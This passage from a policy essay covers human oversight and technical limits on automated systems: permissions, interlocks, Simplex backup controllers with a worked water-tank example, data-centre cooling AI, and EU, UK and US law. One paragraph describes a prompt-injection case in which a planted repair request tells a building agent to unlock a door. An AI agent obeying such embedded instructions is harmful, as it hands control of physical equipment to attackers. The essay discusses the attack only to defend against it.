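Investigators also have to be able to match records from different companies. If the companies use different case numbers and their clocks disagree, an investigator may be unable to connect a network failure at 10:02 with a fine at 10:03. A shared case number and synchronised clocks would solve much of this problem. In the case of the resident with nine fines, an investigator could then trace the error back beyond the camera and the reviewer to the municipality's failure to store the new plate.

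Norval and colleagues want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to the people who need them. They do not think everyone needs to see the source code. It may be enough to know that one company's prediction went into another company's service, because investigators then know where to look next. Proportionality matters here because a log of every scanned plate would also show where residents had been. The surveyed municipalities delete the data immediately when a car has a valid parking right, which protects privacy and still lets them keep evidence for disputed fines.

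Drivers need some of this information too. At the time of the survey, none of the nine municipalities mentioned the scan car in its fines, and most did not tell drivers they could ask for the photographs. A driver fined because the software confused their plate with another would not know what to dispute.

However, records don't make anyone act. Robodebt went ahead despite earlier written legal advice against it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires a responsible person, and a log can't replace one.

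### The case for automation

Human officials are biased too, and their bias is often harder to detect. The grants officer who noticed a student's car may never have written the reason down. Only a controlled experiment revealed the recruiters' preference for women, described earlier. An auditor can test software by submitting two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and can repeat the test thousands of times. This is easiest when the software follows fixed rules. If it uses a model that keeps learning, the auditor has to repeat the test after each change.

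Slow decisions also do harm. A family that waits three months for a benefit may fall behind on rent even if the official eventually decides correctly. When software applies the same wrong rule to everyone, an agency can find and refund all the affected people together, whereas the mistakes of a thousand officials would have to be found one by one. Robodebt shows the limit of this advantage, because the government spent years defending the rule before it refunded anyone.

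Returning decisions to humans does not guarantee mercy either. Dutch officials and judges upheld the all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefits for years. The lack of data on parking inspectors' mistakes also favours automation, because nobody can show that the old system was more accurate.

The argument for automation is strongest when the data contain every fact that matters. A camera measures speed better than a police officer, and the reason for speeding seldom changes whether the driver broke the limit. But whether a parked car deserves a fine can depend on a card behind the windscreen or a person carrying boxes. Two of the surveyed municipalities therefore use scan cars to find possible violations but always send an inspector to look before anyone issues a fine.

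## Technical limits on what the system may do

The two Dutch municipalities that always send an inspector have limited what their parking software can do. Such limits matter most when nobody can check each action, because they still apply when a supervisor is busy or has stopped paying attention.

### Permissions

Engineers can start by deciding which data and devices the software can access. The table lists four levels of permission for a water company, with stricter approval requirements where mistakes are harder to undo.

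| Permission | Approval rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read data | Managers approve the access once and review it regularly | The software forecasts demand from tank levels |
| Recommend | A person decides on each recommendation | It suggests starting a second pump |
| Act reversibly | People approve a range in advance, and the software acts within it | It changes a pump's speed |
| Act irreversibly | A person approves each action, unless the harm would come first and a tested rule covers it | It releases untreated sewage into a river |

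A limit is most reliable when the equipment enforces it. If the software's account has no permission to open a valve, the software cannot open it, whatever it outputs. CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to give AI its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can tell its commands from those of staff and other machines.

Even read access carries some risk, because an attacker may be able to use the connection to get into the control network. The agencies therefore prefer designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI but gives it no persistent access.

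Whether an action is reversible depends on how soon someone notices it. Turning off the heating in a block of flats is easy to undo in October, but on a January night it may harm a frail tenant before morning. Small steps can also add up, so the limit has to cover the total change as well as each step. Software allowed to raise a room's temperature by half a degree every five minutes can raise it by 6 degrees in an hour.

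### Interlocks

Software with permission to act can still send a dangerous command. An interlock is a simple device, without AI, that blocks such a command regardless of why the AI sent it. Many traffic signals have an interlock that overrides the controller and switches the junction to flashing lights if two conflicting streams of traffic get a green light at once.

Designers can also write a fixed limit into software. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a home-heating trial in which a rule blocked any target temperature below 17°C from either of two controllers. The thermostat's built-in software also restricted the range. This second limit is more independent because it would probably still work if the computer running the first one crashed.

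*Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, discusses this approach. It gives engineers non-binding guidance on both AI inside safety devices and non-AI safety devices around equipment that AI controls. Following an established series of safety standards, it puts designing out the hazard first, adding protective devices second, and giving users information last. For a water tank, these measures would be, in order, an overflow pipe to a drain, a float switch that shuts off the inflow, and a warning in the operator's manual.

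TR 5469 does not rule out AI inside the protective device itself, but it notes that mature safety standards don't cover this and that some forbid it. One difficulty is that, unlike a float switch, a model that keeps learning drifts away from the behaviour engineers tested.

However, interlocks are crude. Each responds to one condition, usually by cutting something off, which can make problems worse elsewhere. In the 2025 blackout, for example, relays disconnected Spanish power plants from the grid, which made conditions worse on the rest of it.

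### A backup controller

If the equipment has to keep running, engineers can add a second controller that takes over from the AI. The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, according to Crenshaw (2008). *GURU* (2026) reports that aerospace engineers have since applied it to aircraft and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies it to neural networks. It describes an advanced controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

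The monitor repeats the same steps at every check:

1. It reads the state of the equipment.
2. It works out the worst state that the advanced controller could bring about before the next check.
3. It tests whether the safe controller could still recover from that state.
4. If so, the advanced controller stays in charge. If not, the safe controller takes over immediately.

Suppose an AI controls the valve that fills a water tank. The tank has a floor area of 200 square metres and overflows at 5 metres. The valve lets in at most 0.2 cubic metres a second, so the water rises by at most 6 centimetres a minute, even if nobody is using any. The monitor checks the level once a minute, the valve takes two minutes to close, and the sensor may read up to 5 centimetres too low. The safe controller does only one thing, which is to close the valve. It must take over above this level:

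switching level = overflow level − fastest rise × (time between checks + reaction time) − sensor error

With these figures, the switching level is 5.00 − 0.06 × (1 + 2) − 0.05 = 4.77 metres. The table shows the monitor's calculation for three readings.

| Sensor reading | Highest possible level now | Highest level at the next check | Peak if the valve starts to close then | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
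| 4.50 m | 4.55 m | 4.61 m | 4.73 m | The AI stays in charge |
| 4.70 m | 4.75 m | 4.81 m | 4.93 m | The AI stays in charge |
| 4.80 m | 4.85 m | 4.91 m | 5.03 m | The safe controller takes over now |

In the last case, the level peaks at no more than 4.97 metres because the valve starts to close a minute earlier. The engineers can be confident of this without understanding the AI, as long as they are right about the tank, the valve, the sensor and the monitor.

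They can be wrong about those too. If the company adds a second pipe that doubles the inflow and nobody updates the monitor, a tank that reads just under 4.77 metres could receive enough water to reach 5.18 metres, and 36 cubic metres would spill. The correct switching level would be 4.59 metres.

Slow equipment makes the limit more restrictive. With a valve that takes 20 minutes to close, the AI would have to give up control at 3.69 metres, leaving about a quarter of the tank mostly unused. For more complicated equipment, engineers also have to estimate the set of states from which the safe controller can recover. If their estimate is cautious, the controller interrupts the AI too often. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), recalculating the set while the equipment runs gives the AI more freedom, but a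 small computer may not finish in time.

The system also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If the AI took over again at 4.76 metres, the two controllers might alternate every few minutes, which Nesti and colleagues warn can make a system unstable. One remedy is to set a lower threshold for the return, so that the AI regains control of the tank only below, for example, 4.50 metres.

Nesti and colleagues tested their design on a pendulum that a motor keeps upright and on a small rover. The backup prevented faults caused by the AI on both machines, though both are much simpler than a city's water network. They ran the AI and the backup on a single chip, with software that keeps them apart. This saves space and power, but both stop if the chip fails.

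*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what engineers should check for such shared weaknesses, including sensors, power, processors, communication and timing. It also recommends verifying that the monitor detects hazards early enough. The tank's AI and monitor share a level sensor, so a separate float switch is worth having. A second copy of the same AI would be a poor backup. According to *GURU*, the main concern with digital controls in nuclear plants is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs.

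### When stopping is not safe

A backup controller needs a safe state to put the equipment in. A second ISO and IEC document, the technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024), defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. It classifies uncertain states as unsafe. Switching a machine off often does not put it in a safe state by this definition.

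| Equipment | What can happen if it simply stops | A better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | It blocks the road, as some did in the San Francisco blackout | Leave the traffic lane, then stop |
| Drainage pump in an underpass | Rain floods the street | Float switches start and stop the pump at fixed levels |
| Traffic signal | The junction goes dark | A fixed timing plan |
| Home heating in winter | Rooms become dangerously cold | An ordinary thermostat at a fixed temperature |

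Some states are safe only for a limited time. If residents draw 0.05 cubic metres a second from the tank after its valve closes, the level falls from 4.9 metres to a minimum of 1 metre in 4 hours and 20 minutes. The water company therefore needs both a controller that can close the valve and someone who can reopen it within that time.

To be controllable under TS 8200, a system must make its state known to whoever controls it, and it must accept and carry out their instructions. A machine that can't receive or carry out instructions, perhaps because a network has failed, is in an "out of control state", even if it is otherwise working normally. Designers should choose states that qualified people can observe and that last long enough to test. They should also plan how one controller releases the equipment and another takes over, including how much time and effort the handover takes and what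 either side may be unsure about.

Sharma and Pursiainen conclude from the two ISO documents that infrastructure operators should accept more autonomy only if they can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. TS 8200 calls controllability a technical prerequisite for human oversight, but it allows the controller to be a human or "another external agent", so a system could meet these conditions with other software in control.

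### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced software that recommended cooling settings for data centres. Operators learned some useful practices from it but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In 2018 Google let the software control the cooling directly at several sites.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controlled data centre cooling within set limits. Every five minutes, AI in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors and predicted the effects of possible actions. It discarded low-confidence actions and any that would break limits set by the operators. It then sent the best remaining action to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against a separate set of limits before carrying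 it out. If the AI broke a limit anyway, the system switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also turn off AI control at any time, and ordinary rule-based automation would take over smoothly.

The software cut the energy used for cooling by around 30 per cent on average, up from 12 per cent at its launch. The earlier recommendations had saved around 40 per cent, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The 30 and 40 per cent figures may have different baselines, but Gamble and Gao acknowledge that Google gave up some savings by keeping the AI within a narrower range for safety. They expected to widen that range as the technology matured.

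DeepMind and Google later tried a similar method in ordinary buildings, working with Trane, a maker of building controls. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live tests on a university campus and in a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and the existing controller alternated days for three months at each site. The AI used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. The AI only set targets for the existing controllers to follow, and it handed control back when it had no safe action left (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

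The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting conditions, such as water temperatures. The software could guarantee compliance with the limits on actions because it discarded forbidden commands. For the limits on conditions, it had to predict what would happen, and the prediction could be wrong. The limits were also difficult to write. Building managers could easily recognise unacceptable situations when they saw them but found it very hard to list them all in advance. Some limits conflicted, so that at times no action was permitted. Others were so tight that even the existing controller broke them, and the researchers had to revise these with Trane.

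Companies and researchers have continued this work. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes AI that runs on a device inside a building, keeps learning from the building's data, and sets the cooling valves every five minutes within safety limits. The design also limits how much a single corrupt sensor reading can affect its forecasts. Jim Gao now runs Phaidra, which sells AI for data centres. In March 2026 Phaidra announced "agentic liquid cooling" with the computing companies CoreWeave and Applied Digital, according to its *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure*.

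Independent evidence is harder to find than announcements. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the algorithms. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may not predict savings at another site. Energy savings are also a poor measure of safety, so a buyer would want to know how often the limits blocked an action, how often the backup took over, and whether it worked.

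### Language models and agents

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners in Australia and elsewhere covers language models and AI agents in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. AI agents are programs that can choose and carry out actions by themselves.

The agencies advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions because they are not reliable enough. A model can produce a plausible but false reading, and developers usually add some randomness, so the same input may produce different outputs. This makes it hard to test a model the way an engineer tests a relay. The agencies say that predictive models are typically used near the equipment, where they may detect faults or forecast maintenance, while language models are typically used in office systems, on data exported from the control network.

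For AI that directly controls equipment, the guidance recommends:

- limiting active control without a human in the loop
- keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control
- setting performance and safety thresholds at which this happens
- testing the AI away from live equipment first

Google's cooling system fits the second recommendation well but not the first, since nobody approved each action, which its operators had found too much work. It is reasonable to ask a person to approve a few unusual actions a day, but when a system issues a command every five minutes, limits and a tested backup probably provide better protection than a tired reviewer. The agencies allow for this by suggesting that operators use thresholds, separate sensors or changes in the equipment's state to decide when a person must step in.

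Language-model agents add a further problem because they may follow instructions contained in the text they read. If an agent that manages an office building reads repair requests, an attacker could submit one telling it to unlock the loading door. The agencies list this kind of attack, called prompt injection, among the risks of AI in operational technology. Telling the agent to ignore such orders helps only if it obeys, which the attacker is trying to prevent. Denying the agent's account permission to unlock the door gives much stronger protection.

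The building's owner could let the agent read temperatures, draft work orders and set rooms to between 20 and 24°C without asking. Unlocking an outside door or turning off the ventilation would need a staff member's approval. That person should see the exact command, because the agent's summary of it may be wrong.

Researchers are building this separation into their designs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies Simplex to systems built with large AI models. The advanced controller can propose any action but can affect equipment only while the monitor allows it. *GURU* places a rules engine between AI agents and validated conventional software. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of language models that advise industrial plants, the model proposes an action and a separate evaluator accepts it or records the first check the action failed. *ADMITBench*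 measures the quality of advice and does not protect a working plant. A buyer can't tell from the word "agentic" in a product's name, as in Phaidra's liquid cooling, whether the product has such a separation or even uses a language model.

### What limits leave undecided

Limits can prevent particular harms without making the system's goal fair. Software that minimises pumping costs could obey a limit that stops tanks from overflowing and still leave a hilltop district with weak water pressure every evening. An engineer could add a minimum pressure for every district, but only after someone had noticed the problem and decided that those residents deserved better. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a related gap in vehicles, where most safety monitors check whether the car will hit something or leave the road but not whether it can still complete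 its journey.

Backup controllers also work better for equipment than for decisions about people. A monitor can calculate whether a tank will overflow, but no sensor can measure whether a suspicion is fair, and a backup controller can't undo an arrest. Limiting the software's permissions is more useful for decisions like these. A city can let software flag drivers but not fine them, or let it issue fines but not collect the money while an objection is pending.

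The calculations also cover only the states that someone included. The tank's monitor relies on the valve closing when told to and on the tank not leaking. Engineers can treat any reading outside the expected range as unsafe, which catches some unforeseen problems, but not a sensor stuck on a normal reading. The building managers in Luo and colleagues' study could not list every unacceptable situation in a cooling plant, and a city has far more equipment and many more people who could be harmed.

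Limits can also loosen over time. Each extension may seem reasonable after a year without accidents, as Google's plan to widen its cooling range did, but that year may not have included any of the events the limit was meant to guard against. Before a city allows an extension, its own engineers should recalculate the switching points and retest the fallback under the new conditions.

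## Laws that require human oversight

Much of the guidance that recommends a fallback is voluntary, including CISA's principles and the ISO/IEC report on functional safety, but laws can make human oversight compulsory. In the EU, data protection law gives rights to people who are the subject of a decision, and the AI Act imposes duties on the companies that make AI systems (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers).

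### Decisions by software alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises the decision and includes safeguards. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

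The rule's reach depends heavily on the word "solely". A city could let software choose whom to fine, then pay someone to click "approve". *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) points out that if courts read such a rule literally, any nominal human involvement is enough to escape it, so the rule may even encourage rubber-stamping. European data protection authorities try to prevent this with guidance that requires human involvement to be meaningful rather than token. A Dutch parking reviewer who spends three seconds on two photographs may not meet that standard.

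The EU's Court of Justice dealt with another way around Article 22 in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have had no protection, because SCHUFA had not refused the loan and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

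A company that sells fraud scores to a welfare office could be in SCHUFA's position if officials nearly always follow the scores. The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Under some guidance, regulators should treat an algorithm's decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with it too often. This makes sense for an inaccurate system, but reviewers of a very accurate one would have to overrule some correct outputs to show that they were involved.

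### What the AI Act demands

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page in its online guide to the Act, gives the current text of the main rule. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

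- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Public authorities may not use a system that is missing from the EU's register.

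These rules cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, especially the power to intervene and the knowledge to do so. They are weaker on working conditions. "Necessary support" could include enough colleagues, but the Act doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise or specify how quickly that person must be able to act. Awareness of automation bias is not a reliable protection either. In a European Commission experiment, researchers warned recruiters about this bias, but the recruiters still followed a discriminatory model as readily as a fair one.

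An inspector could check for a stop button in a few minutes, but would need much longer to find out whether operators press it at the right time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of how well oversight works. Checklists are likely to be popular because they are cheap, but a control room could pass one even if its operators miss most errors.

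### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition in public places. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. One of them can be the person operating the system, according to the Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The second person may therefore be a colleague who already knows what the first decided.

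The rule does not apply to police, border, migration or asylum authorities where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. But these authorities can detain people, so a false match may do the most harm where a government can drop the second check. The argument for the exception is that a wanted person may have left the station before a second officer looks at the image. A country could address this by letting one officer approach the person but requiring a second officer to check the match before an arrest.

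### Later dates

Most of these duties have not started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed them by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The table shows the effect on different systems.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| A new model for a use listed in Annex III, first sold or put into service from 2 December 2027 | From the start |
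| An older model used by a private company | Only after a significant change to its design |
| An older model intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts | From 2 August 2028 for new models |

The exemption depends on when the first unit of a model went on the market. A private water company could therefore buy a system in 2029 and have no duties under these rules if the provider had sold the same model before December 2027 and had not significantly changed its design. Infrastructure equipment can stay in use for decades, so the exemption could outlast the delay by many years.

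The EU said it postponed the rules because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were behind schedule, as were the national authorities that would check them. Enforcing the rules in August 2026 might have produced a lot of paperwork but little oversight.

The amendment also weakened a duty that applies to AI of every risk level. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Until the high-risk rules start, this is the AI Act's only training duty that covers someone who supervises a city's pumps.

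### Which infrastructure counts as high-risk

AI for road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity is high-risk only if it is a safety component. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such dangers. According to the amendment's introduction, the provider determines that purpose, and systems meant solely for efficiency, automation or convenience are excluded.

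The Commission issued draft guidelines on the category in 2026 and consulted on them until 23 June. According to a law firm's summary, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), they add the condition that the deployer must be a "critical entity", an organisation that its government has designated under a separate directive on resilience. The same software could then be high-risk at one town's utility but not at the next town's, if only the first utility is a critical entity. The guidelines are not binding, and according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

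The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists examples from this draft. AI is high-risk if it monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, but not if it only analyses traffic. An adaptive signal like the ones in Beijing would therefore be covered in Europe if it met the other conditions. The distinction is harder to follow for electricity. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as grid stability, but another example excludes AI that only flags anomalies for a human operator to check, even though that operator may well be making a decision about grid stability.

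The draft also excludes AI that warns a control centre of a coming power cut, because a false warning does not cause one. Here the Commission treats the human operator as a reason to regulate the software less. But a missed warning can be dangerous too. Operators who have relied on such a tool for years may stop looking for the signs themselves, and Spain's operators had only seconds to respond once the voltage rose.

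The draft goes too far when it excludes tools that operators depend on in an emergency from the high-risk category. There is still a reasonable argument for keeping the category small. If it included every forecast and maintenance tool, utilities would spend money on compliance that could go to pipes, and inspectors would have less time for the systems that open valves.

### A city reroutes its water

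Suppose a burst main leaves a city short of water. Software adjusts valves to keep the pressure up in most districts but lowers it in one, where a resident uses a home dialysis machine that needs a steady supply of water. The table shows which of the European rules would help.

| Rule | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably not if the software uses only pressure and flow readings; possibly if it uses household data to choose whose supply to cut |
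| AI Act Articles 14 and 26, on oversight | Only if the software is a safety component and the utility is a critical entity |
| AI Act Article 27, on assessing the effect on people's rights before use | No, even if the system is high-risk |
| AI Act Article 86, on explaining a decision to the person affected | No, even if the system is high-risk |

Whether the software is a safety component may depend on how the provider describes it. If its stated purpose is to protect the hospital's supply during a burst, it has a safety function. A provider that gives the purpose as reducing leaks and pumping costs can call the software optimisation, even though it may move the same valves. The city could reply that a failure would endanger health, which is enough to meet the definition. The Commission's examples for water include an AI pressure sensor and a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting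 drinking water, but no system that reroutes the supply.

If the software is high-risk, the utility needs a trained operator with authority to override it and a stop procedure that leaves the network in a safe state. These would improve on a system with neither, but the Act would not specify whether the operator needs a pressure reading from a separate sensor, how often staff must practise running the valves by hand, or which district should lose pressure first. Even a well-trained operator could follow the procedure correctly without learning about the dialysis machine.

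The resident has even fewer rights. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on most high-risk systems in Annex III, but not those for critical infrastructure. *Article 27* makes the same exception to the duty to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights. Lowering the water pressure in one district affects everyone who lives there, though lawmakers may have thought of infrastructure as equipment that doesn't make decisions about individuals. Laws on water supply still apply and may protect some residents.

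A city can act before the Court of Justice resolves these questions. McCann FitzGerald notes that deployers can demand high-risk compliance in their procurement documents. A city could add a test of manual operation and a register of residents who depend on water for medical treatment.

### Canada, Britain and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more human involvement in federal departments' administrative decisions when the stakes are higher. Departments must complete a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels, based on how seriously a decision could affect people and how hard it would be to reverse. At the two lower levels, software can make decisions without direct human involvement. In the 2021 version that Green quotes, decisions with a "high" or "very high" impact need specific points at which a human can intervene, and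 a human must make the final decision.

Requiring a person to make the final decision only when the stakes are high concentrates staff time on the cases where a mistake does the most harm. This helps only if the person improves those decisions, which depends on how accurate the system is and what else the person knows. A department could comply by giving the final decision to an official who has no more information than the software.

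Britain has relaxed its version of the European rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, allows organisations to make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about the decision, let them respond, and give them a way to contest it and obtain human intervention. For many decisions, a person now has to take part only if someone complains. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which makes it harder for organisations to defend a token human approval as real oversight.

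On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office (*We need to draw a line in the sand*), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. The compact would be useful only if it defined control carefully. No country could comply with a requirement that humans approve every action, because relays disconnect customers within a second of a power station failing, too fast for a person to approve. But almost any system would qualify if control meant only that humans had written the rules at some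 point.

American rules vary by state. Washington requires "meaningful human review" when government agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires operators of AI that controls critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy that considers recognised standards. They can write it after they deploy the system, so the law does not ensure that a manual fallback works on the first day. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to be able to switch the AI off and return to human control.

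New York's LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, originally required continuing human review when state agencies automated certain decisions about people. Legislators amended it in early 2025, and the revised law focuses on disclosing automated tools for employment decisions and keeping an inventory of AI systems. The inventory helps residents find out which systems the state uses, but it does not give them a person who can change a decision.

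### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them by the role they give people.

| Approach | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by software | 20 | A token human is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Insist that staff keep their discretion | 14 | People often override algorithms when they shouldn't |
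| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | The documents don't define it precisely, and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

Green finds that "meaningful" human oversight usually means that a reviewer can disagree with the system, understands it and considers other information. American judges can already disagree with the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. According to research Green cites, they often do so to detain people whom the algorithm would release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists even after training. In an early study of live facial recognition in London, police judged the software's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

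Green also criticizes oversight rules for making bad systems look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a defendant challenged the use of the COMPAS reoffending score in sentencing. The state's supreme court allowed it because judges kept their discretion, and upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular. If the score cannot change any sentences, courts have no reason to use it, and if it does change some, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

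Oversight rules can also shift blame. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The investigators had made mistakes, but the chief acknowledged that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that the people who chose such error-prone software should answer for the arrest, and that a promise of human review lets them praise the software for its successes and blame their staff for its failures.

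Green's conclusion that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is too broad. The evidence is strongest for officials who review predictions about people. The reviewers at Kenwood High School correctly cancelled the gun alert within two minutes, and the call screeners in Allegheny County resisted some of their tool's mistakes, as Green acknowledges. Even a mediocre reviewer can help when most alerts are false. The criticism also concerns human judgement at the moment of a decision, so it does not apply directly to engineers who set limits in advance or operators who can shut down a pump.

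### Making agencies prove their case first

Green proposes to put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to publish a written justification and get approval from the public or an elected body. The justification would first address whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the software became. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

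| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or entirely automatic | Mostly or entirely human; an algorithm may help if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or entirely human; an algorithm may help if research shows a benefit | Entirely human |

The software in a parking scan car may read number plates very accurately, but deciding who deserves a fine takes discretion. Parking fines therefore belong in the top right of the table, which supports the practice of the two Dutch municipalities that always send an inspector. Pumps running within tested limits would usually belong in the top left, where Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse.

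If people are to make decisions with the software, the agency would also have to show that the combination works. Green suggests starting with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then testing the staff who would use the system. The agency could introduce the system only if these tests showed better decisions and effective oversight. It would then monitor the system in use, for example by checking whether staff override the software more often for one ethnic group.

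An elected body would review the justification before the system went into use. Green points to American cities whose councils approve surveillance technology, and suggests that state and federal agencies ask for public comments and respond to them, as they do when they make regulations. Robodebt might not have passed such a review, since government lawyers had advised that its method did not comply with the law.

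The proposal has weaknesses. The agency that wants a system would write the case for it, and a council without technical staff could approve a bad one. A small town could hardly afford two rounds of experiments before buying parking software, though a national body could test common products once and publish the results. Rare emergencies are harder to test because a trial may not include the failure that matters. Even so, Green's approach would produce evidence that the AI Act does not clearly require, such as how many errors reviewers catch.

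### Reasons to keep human review

Many defenders of human review value it for more than accuracy. Some argue from dignity. Studies that Green cites found that people consider algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones and feel dehumanised when software evaluates them. The computer scientist Reuben Binns argues that individual justice requires human judgement, because a person can consider the particulars of a case. For example, Dutch prosecutors could once reduce a speeding fine if a traffic sign had been missing, but the automatic system that followed could not.

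These arguments support having a reviewer who listens, even if the reviewer makes more mistakes than the software. A reviewer who clicks through dozens of images a minute gives the driver neither dignity nor individual attention, so the arguments don't support that kind of review. They are also weaker when a decision requires little judgment. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against a general right to a human decision, and most people would probably accept an automatic refund without wanting to talk to an official.

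Review also lets people contest a decision. Someone who objects to a parking fine can bring a receipt or explain that the software misread the plate, which gives the official handling the objection information that the first reviewer lacked. In the surveyed Dutch municipalities, about half of the objections succeeded. Experiments in which reviewers see only the software's input data may therefore underestimate what a good appeal process can do.

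Green replies that a right to human intervention leaves it to people who have already been harmed to request it, and many don't know about the right or lack the means to use it. This is a serious problem for Britain's new rules, which rely heavily on such requests. A city could reduce the problem by sending the photographs with every fine and suspending payment while an objection is pending.

The remaining argument for requiring human oversight is that people can be held accountable and software cannot. The head of department who approved the system should be the one to sign the justification that Green proposes, because they had time to ask for evidence and the authority to refuse approval. A hurried reviewer has too little influence over a decision to be fairly held responsible for it.

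## Powers of cities and residents to pause or refuse a system

An official who approves a connected system can take responsibility only for the system as it is that day. These systems often change afterwards, so a city also needs a way to pause or withdraw one that is already running.

### How a city loses authority over its sensors

A sensor can serve a new purpose without any new equipment. A camera that counts cars may also record video, which police can use to investigate crimes. Suppliers can also add functions through software updates. *San Diego's AI Battlefield Heats Up* (Abramsky, 2026) reports that many contracts for licence-plate readers and smart cameras allow these updates without local approval. A council that approves a plate-reading camera could end up with one that also looks for patterns in people's movements.

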